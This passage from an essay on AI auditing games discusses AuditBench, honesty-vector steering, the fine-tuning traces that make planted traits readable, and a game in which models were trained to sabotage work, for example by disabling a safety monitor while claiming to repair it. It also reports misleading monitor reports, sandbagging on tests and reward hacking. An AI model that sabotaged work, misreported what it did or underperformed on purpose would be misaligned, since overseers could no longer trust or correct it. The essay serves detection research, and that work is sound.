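The honesty vector did so badly partly because it made models confess to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues computed it from the difference between honest and dishonest answers and added it to the activations. The steered models often admitted to misalignment, and the agent followed these false leads instead of continuing a search that might have succeeded. The vector may have contained a general readiness to confess as well as honesty, much as the vector for test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have contained something related to misbehaviour.

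An auditor who gets a confession from a model should treat it as a hypothesis and look for the behaviour it describes. She should also try the same method on a model with no planted goal. If the method also produces a confession from that model, the first confession is no evidence of a planted goal.

AuditBench can't show how often an auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model without one, because all 56 of its models have one. An agent that assumes every model has a planted behaviour will therefore be correct. The agent is also allowed ten predictions, with no penalty even if nine are wrong.

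In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included innocent models in their game. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor while claiming to repair it. They added two versions without this training. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations across the models and wrote reports. A researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

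The researcher got all five right. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two, although one of those two had once given a clearly misleading report when acting as a monitor. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. The auditor had flagged the damning conversations individually, but lost that evidence when it combined thousands of results. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

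This was a fairly easy game, since the models hadn't been trained to hide what they did. It was also so small that coin tosses would get all five models right about 3% of the time. But it tests whether players claim to find secrets in models that have none, and a beginner can copy that part of the design. A friend can give her several models under neutral names, including the unmodified original, and ask her to say which have a secret before she says what it is.

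### Traces left by the training

A planted trait can also be easier to find than a natural one because of how researchers plant it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and for model organisms those examples are often thousands of texts about a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this training leaves traces in the model's activations even on unrelated text.

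They took 33 model organisms, ran each one and its original on 10,000 random pieces of web text, and calculated a separate average for each of the first five positions in the text:

trace = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

The web text was unrelated to the planted traits. But when the researchers translated the traces into words, with a method similar to the logit lens, many of the words were about the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, one of the words was "Culinary". Adding a trace to the activations made the model write text like its fine-tuning data.

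An AI agent that saw these results and could ask five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without them did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The traces gave a larger relative advantage on details. The agent with the traces described the specifics well for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the best agent without them.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes whatever the input. When the researchers removed the trace, three models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces. A method that finds planted traits from such traces may therefore miss a trait that a model picked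 up by accident during normal training.

This had already affected the secret-keeping models. For the first draft of their follow-up, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models without any unrelated conversations. They later found that this made interpretability methods look unrealistically effective on Taboo. In the revised version, they added ten unrelated examples for every example about the secret. A beginner who downloads a model organism should check how it was trained before she takes credit for finding its secret.

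*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also compares Taboo models with their original. Its method groups similar activations into regions and keeps the regions that appear only after fine-tuning. In 17 of 21 models, at least one of these regions had the secret word among its four closest words. This is a good result for a method that doesn't ask the model anything, but it needs the original model, and traces of narrow training may have helped. To judge the result, readers would also need to know how many regions the method proposed for each model, because each region adds four guesses.

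Traces probably make AuditBench easier too, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Half of the conversations they used to plant behaviours were ordinary, which may partly explain why the models trained on conversations were harder to audit than those trained on documents. If planted behaviours are easier to read from activations than natural ones, the poor results for interpretability tools are more worrying, because the tools had an advantage in these tests.

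### What a win leaves unexplained

An auditor can win without learning anything about how a model works. In AuditBench, having the model continue plain text won 86.6% of games on the easiest models. Their training data included thousands of documents describing their own behaviour, and this method got them to generate similar text. That text reveals what the model was trained on and often how it behaves as a result. The auditor still doesn't know which parts of the network produce the behaviour or whether removing them would stop it.

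Auditors can win the same way with interpretability tools. The agent used the autoencoder items about AI governance to choose its questions, and the model's answers revealed the behaviour. Nobody had to intervene on those items to show that the model used them to produce its sceptical answers.

This may not matter for an audit, since a company that learns its model is secretly loyal to a foreign government doesn't need to know the circuit to decide against releasing it. But someone who enters these games to learn mechanistic interpretability could become good at finding secrets and never practise explaining a mechanism. To learn more from a game, she might continue after she has won by predicting which activations carry the secret word, removing them, and seeing whether the hints change.

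Simple questioning works well enough in many of these games that a researcher following Marks's rule for choosing problems would work on something else. The case for interpretability depends on models that conceal their traits better than these do, and there is some evidence that such models exist. In a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

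### Harder and more realistic games

Researchers can reduce the traces by mixing unrelated data into the training data. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, adding one unrelated text for every ten about the planted facts already weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, their agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. But the smallest Llama model also learned the planted facts less well, so adding too much unrelated data may remove the trait along with the traces.

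They can also vary the training, as AuditBench does. On its hardest models, those trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. A researcher who tested a tool only on the easiest models could have reported a large success. Treutlein and colleagues want future saboteurs to be subtler, hide their intentions, and recognise when someone is testing them.

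Another approach is to let the trait arise in a realistic way. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* studies models that become misaligned after learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. It argues that if a model organism acquires its trait in roughly the way a future model would, the two should represent the trait in roughly the same way. Such model organisms are useful only if they are also easy enough to make in large numbers, which can conflict with making them realistic.

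More natural training also brings back the dilemma Furman described for planted circuits. Marks and colleagues wrote the documents that gave their model its objective, so they could tell whether a team had found it. If a model instead becomes misaligned through its own attempts to cheat, the researchers know how they trained it but may not know exactly what it learned. An auditor who reports something unexpected could then be wrong, or could have found a trait the researchers missed.
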